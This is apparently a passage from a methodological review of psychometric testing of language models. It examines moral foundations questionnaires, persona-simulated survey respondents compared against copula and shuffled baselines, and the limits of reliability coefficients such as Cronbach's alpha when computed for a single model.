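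These studies suggest that a recent model playing suitable personas could produce at least some human-like factors on moral questionnaires. Personality questionnaires may be an easier case, though, because text about people contains many words for extraversion and anxiety. To find out, researchers would have to factor-analyse answers to moral questionnaires, but the studies that have collected such answers mostly report averages.

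### Repeated answers to moral questionnaires

*Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) is an early study of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. The researchers asked each MFQ item 50 times, each time with an example containing a randomly chosen rating, and kept only the most frequent answer. This is a reasonable way to estimate a model's typical rating, but it discards all the variation that a factor analysis would need.

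Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, used the newer MFQ-2 in eight languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo each completed it 100 times per language, which produced 3,200 questionnaires. Aksoy compared average foundation scores between languages, between models and with human respondents. The study did not report correlations between items or foundations, so it does not describe the factor structure of the answers.

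A factor analysis of these data would also need to treat the languages separately. Mistral NeMo scored higher on all six foundations in English, French, Spanish and Russian than in Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Farsi. The difference was 0.84 points for care and 0.60 for proportionality. In pooled data, these differences would make the two foundations correlate at about 0.28, even if they were unrelated within each group of languages. All six foundations would then load on a general factor that reflected only the language of the questionnaire.

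### Political and Norwegian personas

Münker (2025), in *Political Bias in LLMs*, gave the MFQ-30 to 12 open-weight models in four conditions: with no persona, and with the persona of someone politically and ethically liberal, moderate or conservative. Each model answered 50 times per condition. Münker reports how much the answers varied between runs and how far the average foundation scores were from those of American and South Korean groups, but does not report correlations or factors.

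The variance between runs ranged from an average of 0.03 for Mixtral 8x7B to 0.43 for Qwen 72B. It was highest with the moderate persona, perhaps because "moderate" describes a person's views less specifically than "liberal" or "conservative". The liberal versions of the models were also closer to liberal people, at an average distance of 0.67 points, than the conservative versions were to conservatives, at 0.97. Münker takes both results as evidence that the models do not represent political ideologies coherently. But variation between runs does not show whether a model's answers are coherent, because a model could repeat the same incoherent answers every time, or vary its answers while its scores on the care items still rise and fall together.

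Münker's design could not have revealed five foundations. The models answered each question separately, so repeated runs within a condition add only independent noise. The systematic variation comes from differences among four conditions, three with personas and one without, and the averages of four conditions can differ along at most three dimensions. The largest would probably be the contrast between liberal and conservative that Münker wrote into the prompts.

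The Norwegian study by Andersen and Dichas raises a similar problem, because two of its personas almost directly describe the individualizing and binding foundations. One cares about protecting the vulnerable and treating everyone fairly, and the other about loyalty to family and community, respect for institutions and preserving traditions. The researchers added up how much each persona raised the scores for its own group of foundations compared with the other persona. The total, out of a possible 60 points, was 32.6 for Gemma 4, 21.9 for Qwen3-14B and 20.0 for Qwen3-8B. It was below 2 for two of the models that had failed the attention check. The three models that passed the check clearly distinguished the items that fit each description. But a factor analysis of these two personas' pooled answers would return the division between individualizing and binding foundations simply because the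 researchers had written it into the personas.

Without a persona, Gemma 4 ranked both individualizing foundations above all three binding ones, as the Norwegians did, but the gap between the groups was about 11 points instead of 5. The two Qwen3 models placed purity much higher. Qwen3-14B scored 26.7 on it, and the Norwegians scored 20.0. Andersen and Dichas describe this ranking of averages as a structural comparison and say that the high purity score breaks up the binding group, but we cannot tell from averages which foundations vary together.

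Another persona described an ordinary Norwegian survey respondent and contained no foundation scores. With this persona, the squared distance from the Norwegian average fell from 3.65 to 2.05 for Gemma 4 and from 6.26 to 2.37 for Qwen3-14B. Andersen and Dichas find this striking, since the models had no access to the Norwegian answers. But the persona also said that the respondent had a moderate moral outlook typical of Norwegians. Gemma 4 had rated care and fairness about 6 points above the Norwegian average, so an instruction to be moderate would bring its answers closer to that average even if the model had learned nothing about Norway.

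Reversing the numbering of the answer scale lowered Qwen3-8B's estimated chance of passing the attention check from 99% to about 30%, which suggests that the model had been following the digits instead of their meaning. Adding the Norwegian persona raised the chance to about 98%. A persona can thus change whether a model responds to the content of the questions, as well as the views it expresses. If some personas in a sample bring out attentive answers and others careless ones, this difference could appear as a factor.

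Andersen and Dichas also ran an experiment on the models' internal activity, which comes closer to testing structure than their averages do. They recorded a model's activity while it processed a sentence about loyalty and another about betrayal, then added the difference to its activity while it answered the questionnaire. If loyalty, authority and purity formed a binding group inside the model, pushing it towards loyalty should raise the other two as well. In Gemma 4, loyalty rose by 5.7 points, authority by 8.4 and purity by 5.9, while care and fairness fell by almost 8 each.

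This resembles the human division, but the intervention seems mainly to have blurred the distinctions between items. Pushing Gemma 4 in the opposite direction, towards betrayal, raised loyalty by 1.0 point instead of lowering it, and care and fairness fell again, by about 5 points each. Both interventions brought the five scores closer together, to between 26.9 and 30.6 in one case and between 25.2 and 29.9 in the other. The push towards betrayal also brought Gemma 4 nearer to the Norwegian average, with a squared distance of 1.87 instead of 5.42.

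### One hundred personas on the MFQ-30

Costa and colleagues collected the most suitable data for a factor analysis of moral answers. Their 100 personas came from a large collection of synthetic character descriptions and were not written around the moral foundations. The researchers used the personas' answers to measure two properties of each model. Moral robustness is the inverse of the average standard deviation of a persona's repeated answers to the same question. Moral susceptibility is the standard deviation between personas, averaged over the 30 items.

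Model family accounted for 96% of the differences in robustness on a logarithmic scale, but had no clear relation to susceptibility. The Claude models were by far the most robust. Costa and colleagues infer that robustness comes mainly from the later stages of training, in which developers shape a model's behaviour, and that susceptibility comes mainly from the initial training on text. This is plausible, but they did not compare models before and after those later stages.

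Neither measure shows whether the ratings rise and fall together, and Costa and colleagues report no correlations between items and no factors. However, they have published the ratings for every persona and question, which would allow a factor analysis. Randomness would be a minor problem. Even for Grok 4, one of the least consistent models, differences between personas account for roughly 87% of the variance in single ratings, and averaging the ten repetitions would raise this share. Too little variation between personas could be a more serious problem on some foundations. Llama 4 Scout's care ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.32 points between personas, less than half its average across all items, perhaps because it already rates care near the top of the scale.

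With 100 personas and 30 items, the first eigenvalue would have to exceed about 2.4 to be distinguishable from random data. Differences in firmness could still produce a division between individualizing and binding foundations, so a better test would be whether the foundations within each group separate from one another.

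## Simulated respondents against statistical baselines

Even if the 100 personas of Costa and colleagues had human-like moral factors, it would still be unclear how much of the match required a language model. Several recent studies address this question by comparing simulated respondents with statistical procedures that generate answers without a language model. None used the MFQ, and their items instead concern work, politics, social values and personality.

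### The same survey from people, models and a copula

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė made the most detailed comparison. Their human data came from 263 Lithuanian employees, who answered 68 items on work performance, work engagement, attitudes to change and engagement with change. They gave 37 language models profiles of 100 of these employees, but no employee's answers. Each profile had 11 fields, such as age, managerial role and how relevant recent changes at work were to the person. For each employee, each model answered all 68 items in one reply.

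The researchers scored every set of answers for its similarity to the human data:

$$\text{Similarity} = 0.25D + 0.25C + 0.20R + 0.20M + 0.10G$$

Each component has a maximum of 1. *D* compares how often each rating occurs, and *C* is the correlation between the entries of the two 68-by-68 correlation matrices. *R* compares Cronbach's alpha on the attitudes-to-change scale. *M* compares the indirect effect of attitudes on performance through engagement. *G* compares differences between groups, such as managers and other staff.

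The main baseline is a Gaussian copula, a standard method for generating artificial data with realistic correlations. It works in four steps:

1. For each item, record the share of people who chose each rating.
2. Convert every person's ratings into positions on a normal curve, and compute the correlations between items from these positions.
3. Draw 68 random numbers, one per item, from a multivariate normal distribution with those correlations.
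4. Turn each number back into a rating with the recorded shares. Suppose 70% of people chose a rating from 1 to 3 and another 20% chose 4. A draw of 0.8 lies above 79% of the normal curve, so it becomes a 4.

The researcher can repeat the last two steps to generate as many artificial respondents as needed. The copula does not use the content of the items, but it must be fitted to human answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used answers from the 163 employees whom the models did not simulate.

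| Source of the answers | Similarity | *D* | *C* | *R* | *M* | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 100 employees | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Copula fitted to the other 163 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| MiniMax M3, the best model | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Each item drawn independently | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

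The best model therefore only matched the copula, and that tie depends heavily on the indirect-effect component. MiniMax M3 scored higher on this component than the real answers of the people it was simulating, and independent draws, in which no item is related to any other, still scored 0.67. Without this component, and with the other weights rescaled, the best model scores 0.82, the copula 0.85 and the same employees 0.93. With weights that favour indirect effects and group differences, however, the best model scores 0.80 and the copula 0.70.

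A follow-up study, *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), gives another reason not to rely on the total. It scored all sources against the 100 employees alone and added samples of 100 other employees. These samples averaged 0.79, and eight of 47 language models scored higher, so the measure cannot separate the best models from people at this sample size. A classifier trained to recognize simulated respondents did so almost perfectly for each of the original 37 models, but it could not recognize answers from a copula fitted to the whole human sample. The 11 newer models that the follow-up added, among them Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, had a median similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.70 for the older ones.

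Every model clearly beat the independent draws, which serve as the null responder here. The copula is a harder baseline because it copies correlations that arose from real differences between employees. A model that ties with it has reproduced much of the human structure without any human answers to copy. But the copula has no attitudes toward work, and its answers still have nearly human correlations, so a human-looking correlation matrix is weak evidence that the source of the answers holds any attitudes.

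The correlations in the models' answers must come mostly from what the models have learned about which answers go together, rather than from what the profiles reveal about people. In the follow-up, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė predicted each item from the profile fields with a regression fitted to the 163 other employees. The regression's answers scored only 0.23 on the correlation component, while the median language model scored 0.73.

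In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) compared whole respondents by measuring how far real people are from the nearest simulated respondent, relative to the nearest other person. A score of 1 means the simulated sample covers the population as well as another human sample would. On 100 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers social, religious and political values, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. Independent draws scored 1.16 and a Gaussian copula scored 1.04.

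Much of the models' disadvantage came from giving some ratings too often and others too rarely. After Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted these frequencies to match the human ones, the models scored between 1.13 and 1.15, slightly better than independent draws. More capable models and other settings sometimes beat independent draws without the adjustment, but none beat the copula. The comparison favours the baselines, because the researchers fitted them to the same people used for scoring.

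The Norwegian MFQ-30 data would allow a fairer test. A researcher could fit a copula to about 1,000 of the 1,282 respondents and have language models simulate the rest, if the dataset has enough background information for the profiles. The indirect effect has no obvious counterpart in the MFQ, so reporting the correlations and answer frequencies separately would be better than combining them.

### How shuffled items reach a congruence of 0.85

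The similarity score does not include factors, which Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė examined separately. They extracted three factors from each questionnaire, paired the model's factors with the human ones and averaged Tucker's congruence coefficient over the pairs. They then repeated the pairing 500 times with the model's item labels shuffled.

| Questionnaire | Mean congruence | Mean after shuffling | Models that beat shuffled items |
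|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 37 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |

The seven remaining models had no usable factor solution on work performance, so every model that could be tested passed. Work engagement had the highest average congruence, yet ten models failed the test on it. One of them, Nemotron 3 Super, had a congruence of 0.856, above the usual threshold of 0.85 for fair similarity. Researchers sometimes read fair similarity as a sign that two groups share the same structure.

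The reason lies in the average size of the loadings. Suppose that two columns of positive loadings both have a standard deviation of *c* times their mean, and that their ordinary correlation is *r*. Their congruence is then

$$\varphi = \frac{1 + c^2 r}{1 + c^2}$$

Shuffling brings *r* to zero on average but leaves *c* unchanged. If the standard deviation of the loadings is 0.56 times their mean, the shuffled columns still have an average congruence of 0.76, the value found for work engagement. With 17 items, *r* varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.25, so about one shuffle in twenty would give a single pair of columns a congruence above 0.86. Averaging over three pairs narrows this spread, but the chance level is higher for a model whose loadings are more even than in this example.

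Work engagement items likely have such loadings because they all describe a positive relationship to one's job. The work performance questionnaire also includes items about counterproductive behaviour, which probably load near or below zero on the other factors. Shuffling mixes these items with the rest and destroys the match.

A model could fail the test even if it had the human structure, because loadings estimated from 100 respondents are imprecise. In the follow-up, even the copula fitted to the other employees beat shuffled items on only three of the four questionnaires, the same number as the median language model. The 100 employees' real answers passed on all four, but these employees were also part of the human reference sample, which gave their answers an advantage.

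Zakharin and Bates found a general factor in people's answers to the MFQ, so it probably resembles the work engagement scale. If so, a congruence of 0.85 on the MFQ would mean little without a shuffled baseline. Repeating the test on the MFQ would require human loadings from a large sample, several hundred persona questionnaires per model, and shuffling both across all items and within the individualizing and binding groups.

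### Compressed answers and response styles

The simulated employees used a narrower part of the scale than the real ones. The standard deviation of a person's ratings across the 68 items averaged 1.19 points, compared with 0.79 for the models. People chose an endpoint of the scale for 27% of the items and the midpoint for 21%. The models chose an endpoint for about 5% and the midpoint for about 38%.

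Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured yes-saying on the two questionnaires with reverse-keyed items. On average, the models agreed slightly more than people did, by 0.24 human standard deviations. The difference ranged from −0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 1.26 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Before reverse-scoring, forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items correlated negatively in all 31 models they checked, as they should if the personas differ in the trait. Meyer and colleagues found the opposite when they compared models with one another. Giving one model many personas evidently creates differences in content that a panel of models without personas lacks.

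The models' answers to different items were also more strongly correlated than people's. In the follow-up, the average correlation between two items was 0.36 for the median model and 0.25 for the 100 employees. The first eigenvalue accounted for 49% of the variance in the models' answers and 33% in the employees'.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute the higher correlations partly to the compressed range, but compression alone cannot explain them. If every answer moved halfway towards the item's average, all correlations would stay the same. They rise only if the variance specific to each item shrinks proportionally more than the variance the items share. On the performance and engagement items, the standard deviation between respondents was about half as large for the models as for people. If human answers to each item have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.22, as in the full human sample,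 the shared variance is 0.22 and the rest is 0.78. The models' variance is then about 0.25, and with a correlation of 0.36, the shared variance is 0.09 and the rest is 0.16. The shared variance is therefore about two-fifths of its human size, and the rest is about one-fifth.

The extra correlation was spread over all items. Items from the same subscale correlated more strongly than items from different subscales of the same questionnaire, by 0.17 in the median model and 0.15 in the 100 employees. The models' answers thus kept roughly the human separation between subscales but added a dimension common to all items, which makes the subscales harder to tell apart in relative terms. On a test that divides the correlations between subscales by those within them, about two-thirds of the subscale pairs were indistinguishable in the models' answers, compared with one-third in people's answers.

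One item illustrates where the common dimension may come from. When responding to "I don't like changes", the models relied heavily on the profile field for how relevant recent changes were to the person. Their average answers correlated with this field at −0.72, compared with −0.14 for real employees' answers, and correlated at only 0.05 with the answers of the people they were simulating. The models apparently turned a weak human tendency into a rule. If they apply similar rules to many items, all the answers will follow the same few facts about a persona.

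Researchers could use the existing MFQ to measure how often respondents choose endpoints and midpoints, but they would need to add reverse-keyed items to measure yes-saying.

### More coherent than human opinion

In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) found the same excess in political and social attitudes. They compared 28 language models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, on 52 attitude items. The models answered as personas with demographic traits. They estimated polychoric correlations, which treat each rating as a coarse measure of a continuous attitude, and used two measures of what political scientists call constraint, or how strongly opinions are linked.

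One is the share of the variance that the first principal component explains. It would be about 3% for 1,000 people who answered 52 items at random, and it rises when a single dimension, such as left against right, runs through all the items. The other is effective dependence, which uses the determinant of the correlation matrix *R*. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues. It equals 1 if no items are correlated and 0 if some item is perfectly predictable from the others. A simple measure of this kind for *p* items is

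$$1 - |R|^{1/p}$$

Unlike the first component's share, effective dependence also reflects correlations within smaller groups of items. If all 52 items correlated at 0.2, the first component would explain 22% of the variance and effective dependence would be 0.16. If the items instead covered 13 topics with four items each, and correlated at 0.5 within a topic and 0.2 across topics, the first component would explain 23%, but effective dependence would rise to 0.30. With the same correlation between all items, effective dependence would reach 0.30 only at a correlation of 0.34, and the first component would then explain 35%.

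The models' answers had substantially more constraint than people's on both measures. When Barrie and Cerina projected the answers onto the dimensions of the human data, the leading dimension was too strong and much of the secondary structure was missing. Random answering would have produced too little constraint. A faithful simulation would have had a weaker leading dimension and more secondary structure, because people's views on one topic often do not follow from their views on another. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* connects the excess to the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 argument that constraint in the general public is weak and concentrated among the politically engaged.

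Yes-saying is an unlikely explanation, although it could also strengthen a leading dimension. Barrie and Cerina also found that constraint fell far more in the models than in people once they accounted for the persona traits. A tendency to agree regardless of persona would have remained after this adjustment.

Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured this dependence on the persona in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They built 14,000 personas from respondents to the European Social Survey and compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with the respondents' own. The variance explained by the persona was 0.62 times the total variance in human answers for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.47 times for GPT-5-mini, and only 0.19 times for people. The participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions the answers effectively span, was 9.7 for people and between 5.0 and 5.3 for the models.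 It would be 15 if the questions were unrelated and had equal variances. The variation between runs was only 12% of the human variation that the persona left unexplained, so asking the model again did not restore the missing variety.

The personas included answers to a questionnaire on personal values. These values accounted for more than half of what was predictable in Gemini's answers and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's, compared with a third in people's. The persona attribute closest in meaning to a question also tended to dominate the answer. For example, a persona described as devoutly religious might give very similar ratings to every purity item and perhaps every authority item, while religious people differ much more among themselves.

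To repeat these comparisons with the MFQ, researchers would need each person's answers to the individual items, and personas drawn from the same population. The choice of population matters because a model with a single strong dimension might be too coherent compared with Americans but ordinary compared with Wild and colleagues' Ghanaian sample. The secondary dimensions would be more informative than the leading one, because yes-saying can also produce a strong leading dimension.

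### Simulated answers that anticipated human factors

The most favourable results come from researchers who use simulated answers to develop questionnaires. In *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini play about 300 British people in each of four preregistered studies. The prompt gave only an age, a gender and an ethnicity. Two studies tested whether the answers fitted the known factors of an existing scale. In the other two, the researchers wrote new scales and chose the factor structure from the simulated answers before collecting answers from people.

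The simulated data reproduced the intended factors in three of the four studies. For both new scales, the human and simulated samples also passed a test of scalar invariance, which requires the items to have the same loadings and intercepts in both groups. This is a stronger result than a match with published data, because the model could not have learned the human answers to a new scale from its training text. The simulated scores still differed markedly from people's scores in distribution and variance.

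None of Cipriani and colleagues' six hypotheses involves a baseline without a language model. A copula could not have served as one for the new scales, because there were no human answers to fit it to. The appropriate baseline would use only the wording of the items. A researcher could use a text-embedding program to measure how similar the items are in meaning, then draw artificial answers with correlations based on those similarities. If these answers produced the same factors as the simulated people, the simulation would have added nothing to what the wording alone provides.

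Wording could plausibly explain much of the result. Cipriani and colleagues cite evidence that language models can tell from the text which items belong to the same scale. GPT-4o mini also received the whole questionnaire at once, so it could give similar items similar ratings within a reply. The researchers averaged the answers to three differently worded prompts, which reduces noise and strengthens correlations. If two items correlated at 0.25 in single replies and all the noise was independent between prompts, averaging would raise the correlation to 0.50.

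The method is still just as useful for someone testing a draft questionnaire, because items with similar meanings also tend to correlate in people, and an inexpensive prediction of those correlations is valuable whatever its source. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* cites work by Ma and Powell in which language models predicted associations between pairs of attitudes fairly well.

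For *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* (2025), Wang, Zou and colleagues interviewed 357 people, asking 32 questions about their lives and personalities. They gave each transcript to seven language models, which answered a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as that person. The average correlation between the simulated answers and the person's own ranged from 0.43 to 0.52, depending on the model. All participants answered the same items, so item wording cannot explain these correlations, which must come from the transcripts.

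The baselines were other ways of prompting a language model, including a two-hour life interview, which gave broadly similar accuracy. In a trial of the interview, doctoral students read transcripts and rated the participants' personalities, and their ratings correlated with the participants' own at 0.36. The trial used different participants, so the comparison is rough, but the models seem to have judged personality from text at least as well as trained readers. A statistical baseline would be a regression that predicts the answers from the words in other people's transcripts. Even if the models beat it, the differences between simulated respondents would still come from differences between the people interviewed.

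An equivalent study of moral foundations would have to interview several hundred people about moral questions and give them the MFQ. To test whether a model can anticipate moral factors, as in Cipriani and colleagues' last two studies, researchers would need newly written moral items, because the MFQ's items and scoring keys are freely available online. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that their models could reproduce at most 4.7% of the Lithuanian items nearly word for word, but recall of the English MFQ may be much higher. Many MFQ items also name their foundation, as in "respect for authority", so a program that compared only the items' wording could probably recover some of the intended groups.

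## Reliability coefficients computed for a single model

Researchers often report a reliability coefficient, usually Cronbach's alpha, to support a model's moral or personality profile, and treat a value above 0.70 as a sign that the answers are dependable. In research on people, reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between respondents rather than from error. Alpha estimates this share, so it depends on the respondents as well as the scale. Suppose a scale has an alpha of 0.70 in the general population, with real differences contributing 0.70 units of variance and error 0.30. In a group with half as much variance in the trait, real differences would contribute 0.35 units, error would still contribute 0.30, and alpha would fall to 0.54, even though the items are the same and people answer just as carefully.

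*Value Portrait* (2025), a test of the values that language models express, treats each of several models as a respondent and reports alphas between 0.76 and 0.96. These figures suggest that the items of each scale rank the models in similar ways, though a shared response bias could also produce them. They do not measure how stable any one model's answers are. To calculate alpha for one model, researchers have to treat each questionnaire it completes as a separate respondent, and the result depends on why those questionnaires differ.

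### Three patterns of answers from one model

If one model answers the six authority items of the MFQ-30 many times and gives the same answers every time, no item has any variance and alpha is undefined. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave four ratings on a seven-point scale, for fair, just, accurate and intelligent, in each of 210 trials per condition. In one condition all the ratings were 7, so alpha was undefined. In the other, the average was 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and alpha was 0.644. Since ratings are whole numbers, at most 12 of those 210 trials can have contained anything other than 1s. The study rightly attributes the low alpha to the lack of variance and not to a poor fit between the items. For fair and just alone, alpha was 1.00 wherever the ratings varied, because the two words always received the same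 rating within a trial.

Suppose that a model's ratings of different items vary independently from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points per item, about the level that Costa and colleagues found for their least consistent models. The average of six items then has a standard deviation of only 0.12 points, so almost every run gives a score within a quarter of a point of the model's long-run average. Yet the expected alpha is zero, as for any items that vary independently, so the scale would count as useless by the usual standard. In a sample of 100 runs, alpha would typically fall between about −0.4 and 0.3 by chance.

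Finally, suppose half of the runs use a slightly different prompt, which raises every rating by one point. The shift adds a variance of 0.25 that all six items share, on top of the noise variance of 0.09 in each. Two items then correlate at 0.25/0.34, or 0.74, and alpha is 0.94. Every other scale in the questionnaire would have the same alpha, and they would all measure which prompt the researcher used.

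| Behaviour of the model | Standard deviation of the authority score between runs | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Identical answers | 0 | undefined |
| Independent noise | 0.12 | 0 |
| Independent noise and a one-point shift in half of the runs | 0.51 | 0.94 |

The least stable model thus has the highest alpha. Sühr and colleagues found a similar result when they varied only the first answer on the BFI-2 personality questionnaire. Llama 2's alpha averaged 0.96 across the five traits, compared with 0.87 in people. Its high alpha can hardly reflect differences in personality between the runs.

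Alpha also does not show how small the differences between respondents are. It is a ratio of variances, so it stays the same if every answer moves halfway towards the average. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer questions about retirement as simulated Americans. When the prompt described each person only by age, gender and country, scores for future orientation had a standard deviation of 0.16 on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.61 when it included several hundred of the person's real survey answers. They describe the people simulated from demographic details alone as internally consistent but poorly differentiated, a problem that alpha alone would not reveal.

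### Alpha and omega when the factor model does not fit

Sühr and colleagues object to these coefficients even when the answers do vary. Their argument starts from McDonald's hierarchical omega, which measures how much of the variance in a total score comes from one general factor. For a scale with total score *S* and loadings λ on a general factor η, it is

$$\omega_h = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2 \mathrm{Var}(\eta)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}$$

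Omega's numerator contains the loadings from a factor model. If that model reproduces the observed correlations badly, the loadings do not describe the data, and omega is the share of variance due to a factor that may not exist. Alpha equals omega only if the loadings are also equal and the scale contains no smaller factors. Sühr and colleagues conclude that neither coefficient can be interpreted as reliability unless the factor model fits.

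Their own data show that the coefficients could easily mislead. The table gives averages over the five BFI-2 traits for models that answered as 100 personas, with each item asked in a fresh conversation. The CFI, which should be at least 0.95, comes from a one-factor model fitted to each trait.

| Respondents | Alpha | Omega | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
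| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All the coefficients are at least 0.70, and GPT-4's are higher than people's, but none of the CFIs is acceptable. The human CFI of 0.79 is also well below the threshold, so applying the rule strictly would rule out the human alpha too. Sühr and colleagues can reply that a better factor model exists for people. With three narrower factors per trait, the human CFI rises to 0.90, and adding a factor for acquiescence brings the fit to about the accepted level. The software found no solution for that last factor model with the language models' answers.

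The same rule would be a problem for the MFQ-30, because its five-factor model fits most human samples badly. But alpha is computed for one scale at a time, and a scale can fit well by itself even when the whole questionnaire does not. Even with poor fit, alpha can still be read as a lower bound on reliability, however many factors there are, as long as the errors in different items are uncorrelated. That is often a fair assumption for people, but when a language model answers all the items in one conversation, or under a prompt that shifts all its answers, the errors are correlated and alpha can be far too high.

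Reporting several coefficients offers little protection. Because alpha alone has known weaknesses, Serapio-García and colleagues also used omega and Guttman's lambda 6, which is based on how well the other items predict each item. All three coefficients depend on the same covariances between items. In the example of the one-point shift, alpha and omega would be 0.94 and lambda 6 would be 0.93.

### Treating one model as a population

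The standard reply is that a language model is more like a population than a person, and each prompt draws a different respondent from it. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, finds that many studies take this view, often without saying so. Researchers vary the persona, the wording of the items or both, and calculate alpha across the resulting questionnaires. On this view, a high alpha shows that the test reliably captures the traits of that "model-population". Other studies treat the model as one individual and check whether its answers stay the same when the wording or the order of the options changes.

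Of the two views, alpha makes sense only on the population view, but anyone who holds that view has to specify the population. In the earlier example of a model playing traditionalists and liberals, the binding items correlated at 0.5 when the two groups were equally large, which gives a six-item scale an alpha of 0.86. With only ten traditionalists among the 100 personas, the correlation was 0.26 and alpha would be 0.68. Whether the same model meets the usual threshold of 0.70 therefore depends on the mix of personas. Researchers can draw a representative sample of a human population, but nobody has established what a representative sample of prompts would be.

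Researchers who treat a model as a population of personas have to accept that alpha then describes the personas. A high alpha for the authority scale across 100 personas means that the scale separates those personas well. It does not support a claim that the model itself scores 1.6 on authority, because that claim treats the model as an individual. Most moral profiles make claims of this kind.

When a model is tested with reworded prompts, alpha is high if its answers change together from one wording to the next. Ye and colleagues instead describe a high alpha as a sign that the model's answers stay internally consistent across variations of the prompt. But a model that raised or lowered all its answers with each new wording would have a very high alpha, and if it ignored the rewording completely, its alpha would be zero or undefined. This could help explain why, in the review, language models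 often have alphas above 0.8 on personality questionnaires with fixed answer options but do poorly when researchers compare their answers to different versions of the same questions.

### GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 on the MFQ and moral vignettes

The study by Nunes and colleagues is the main example of alphas computed for a single model on a moral questionnaire. They asked whether a model's judgments of concrete cases match the values it endorses in the abstract, and called a mismatch hypocrisy. They measured the abstract values with the MFQ-30 and the concrete judgments with 68 Moral Foundations Vignettes. These are one-sentence scenes, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers, which respondents rate from 1 ("not at all wrong") to 5 ("extremely wrong"). The vignettes cover the five foundations and liberty.

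GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 each completed both instruments 200 times, with each run in a single conversation. The MFQ came first in half of the runs and the vignettes came first in the other half. The researchers shuffled the items and used fairly high temperatures, 1.2 for GPT-4 and 0.85 for Claude. They discarded 18 GPT-4 runs and 42 Claude runs, mostly because these had the wrong number of answers. Two other models, Llama 2 and Gemini Pro, produced too few usable answers to include. The table shows the average alpha across foundations.

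| Respondents | MFQ-30 | Vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| People | 0.74 | 0.87 |

Nunes and colleagues conclude that both models were reasonably consistent within each instrument, but that their MFQ scores barely predicted their vignette ratings. Jung and colleagues seem to swap these two findings when they describe the study as finding "reasonable validity but low reliability". The figures support the original description, with three of the four model alphas above 0.70 and GPT-4's alpha on the MFQ higher than the human one. The evidence for validity was poor because the two instruments did not agree.

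Claude's alpha of 0.46 on the MFQ, the only low one, comes from the part of the study in which its answers were most stable, so it does not show erratic answers. When the MFQ came before the vignettes, Claude answered each of the 30 items the same way in every run. When the vignettes came first, it did so for half of the items. Nunes and colleagues attribute the low alpha to these fixed answers. Items that never vary have no covariance with the other items, which lowers alpha. If three of six items are constant, alpha cannot exceed 0.80 even when the other three are perfectly correlated.

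GPT-4's alpha of 0.81 is no easier to interpret. The model received each half of the MFQ as a list, so earlier answers could have influenced later ones, and differences in yes-saying between runs would also raise alpha. The human alpha of 0.74 comes from differences between people, while GPT-4's comes from differences between repeated answers under the same instructions, so a similar number does not imply a similar kind of consistency. GPT-4's alphas on the MFQ were also lower when the vignettes came first. In that order, it gave the same answer every time to five of the 30 items, which did not happen for any item in the other order.

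Alpha also does not test consistency as Nunes and colleagues describe it. In their example, someone who finds it highly relevant whether people were treated differently, but not whether someone acted unfairly, would seem inconsistent. Alpha cannot detect this because it ignores each item's average rating. If a model rated one of these items about 4 and the other about 1, and both ratings rose and fell by the same amount from run to run, alpha would be 1.

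A similar problem affects the test for hypocrisy. Nunes and colleagues used the five MFQ scores of each run to predict its vignette ratings, with one regression for each of seven groups of vignettes. In human data, the MFQ scores explained 17% to 38% of the variance, and each foundation on the MFQ predicted judgments of the matching vignettes. For GPT-4, they explained 1% to 6%, with an average of 3.6%. Five unrelated predictors would explain about 2.8% in a sample of this size. Two of the 35 coefficients were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. For Claude, the MFQ scores explained 4% to 10%. Its purity score predicted the ratings of all seven groups, and no other score predicted any of them at the 5% level. This looks more like a general tendency to give higher or lower ratings in some runs than like a link between matching values.

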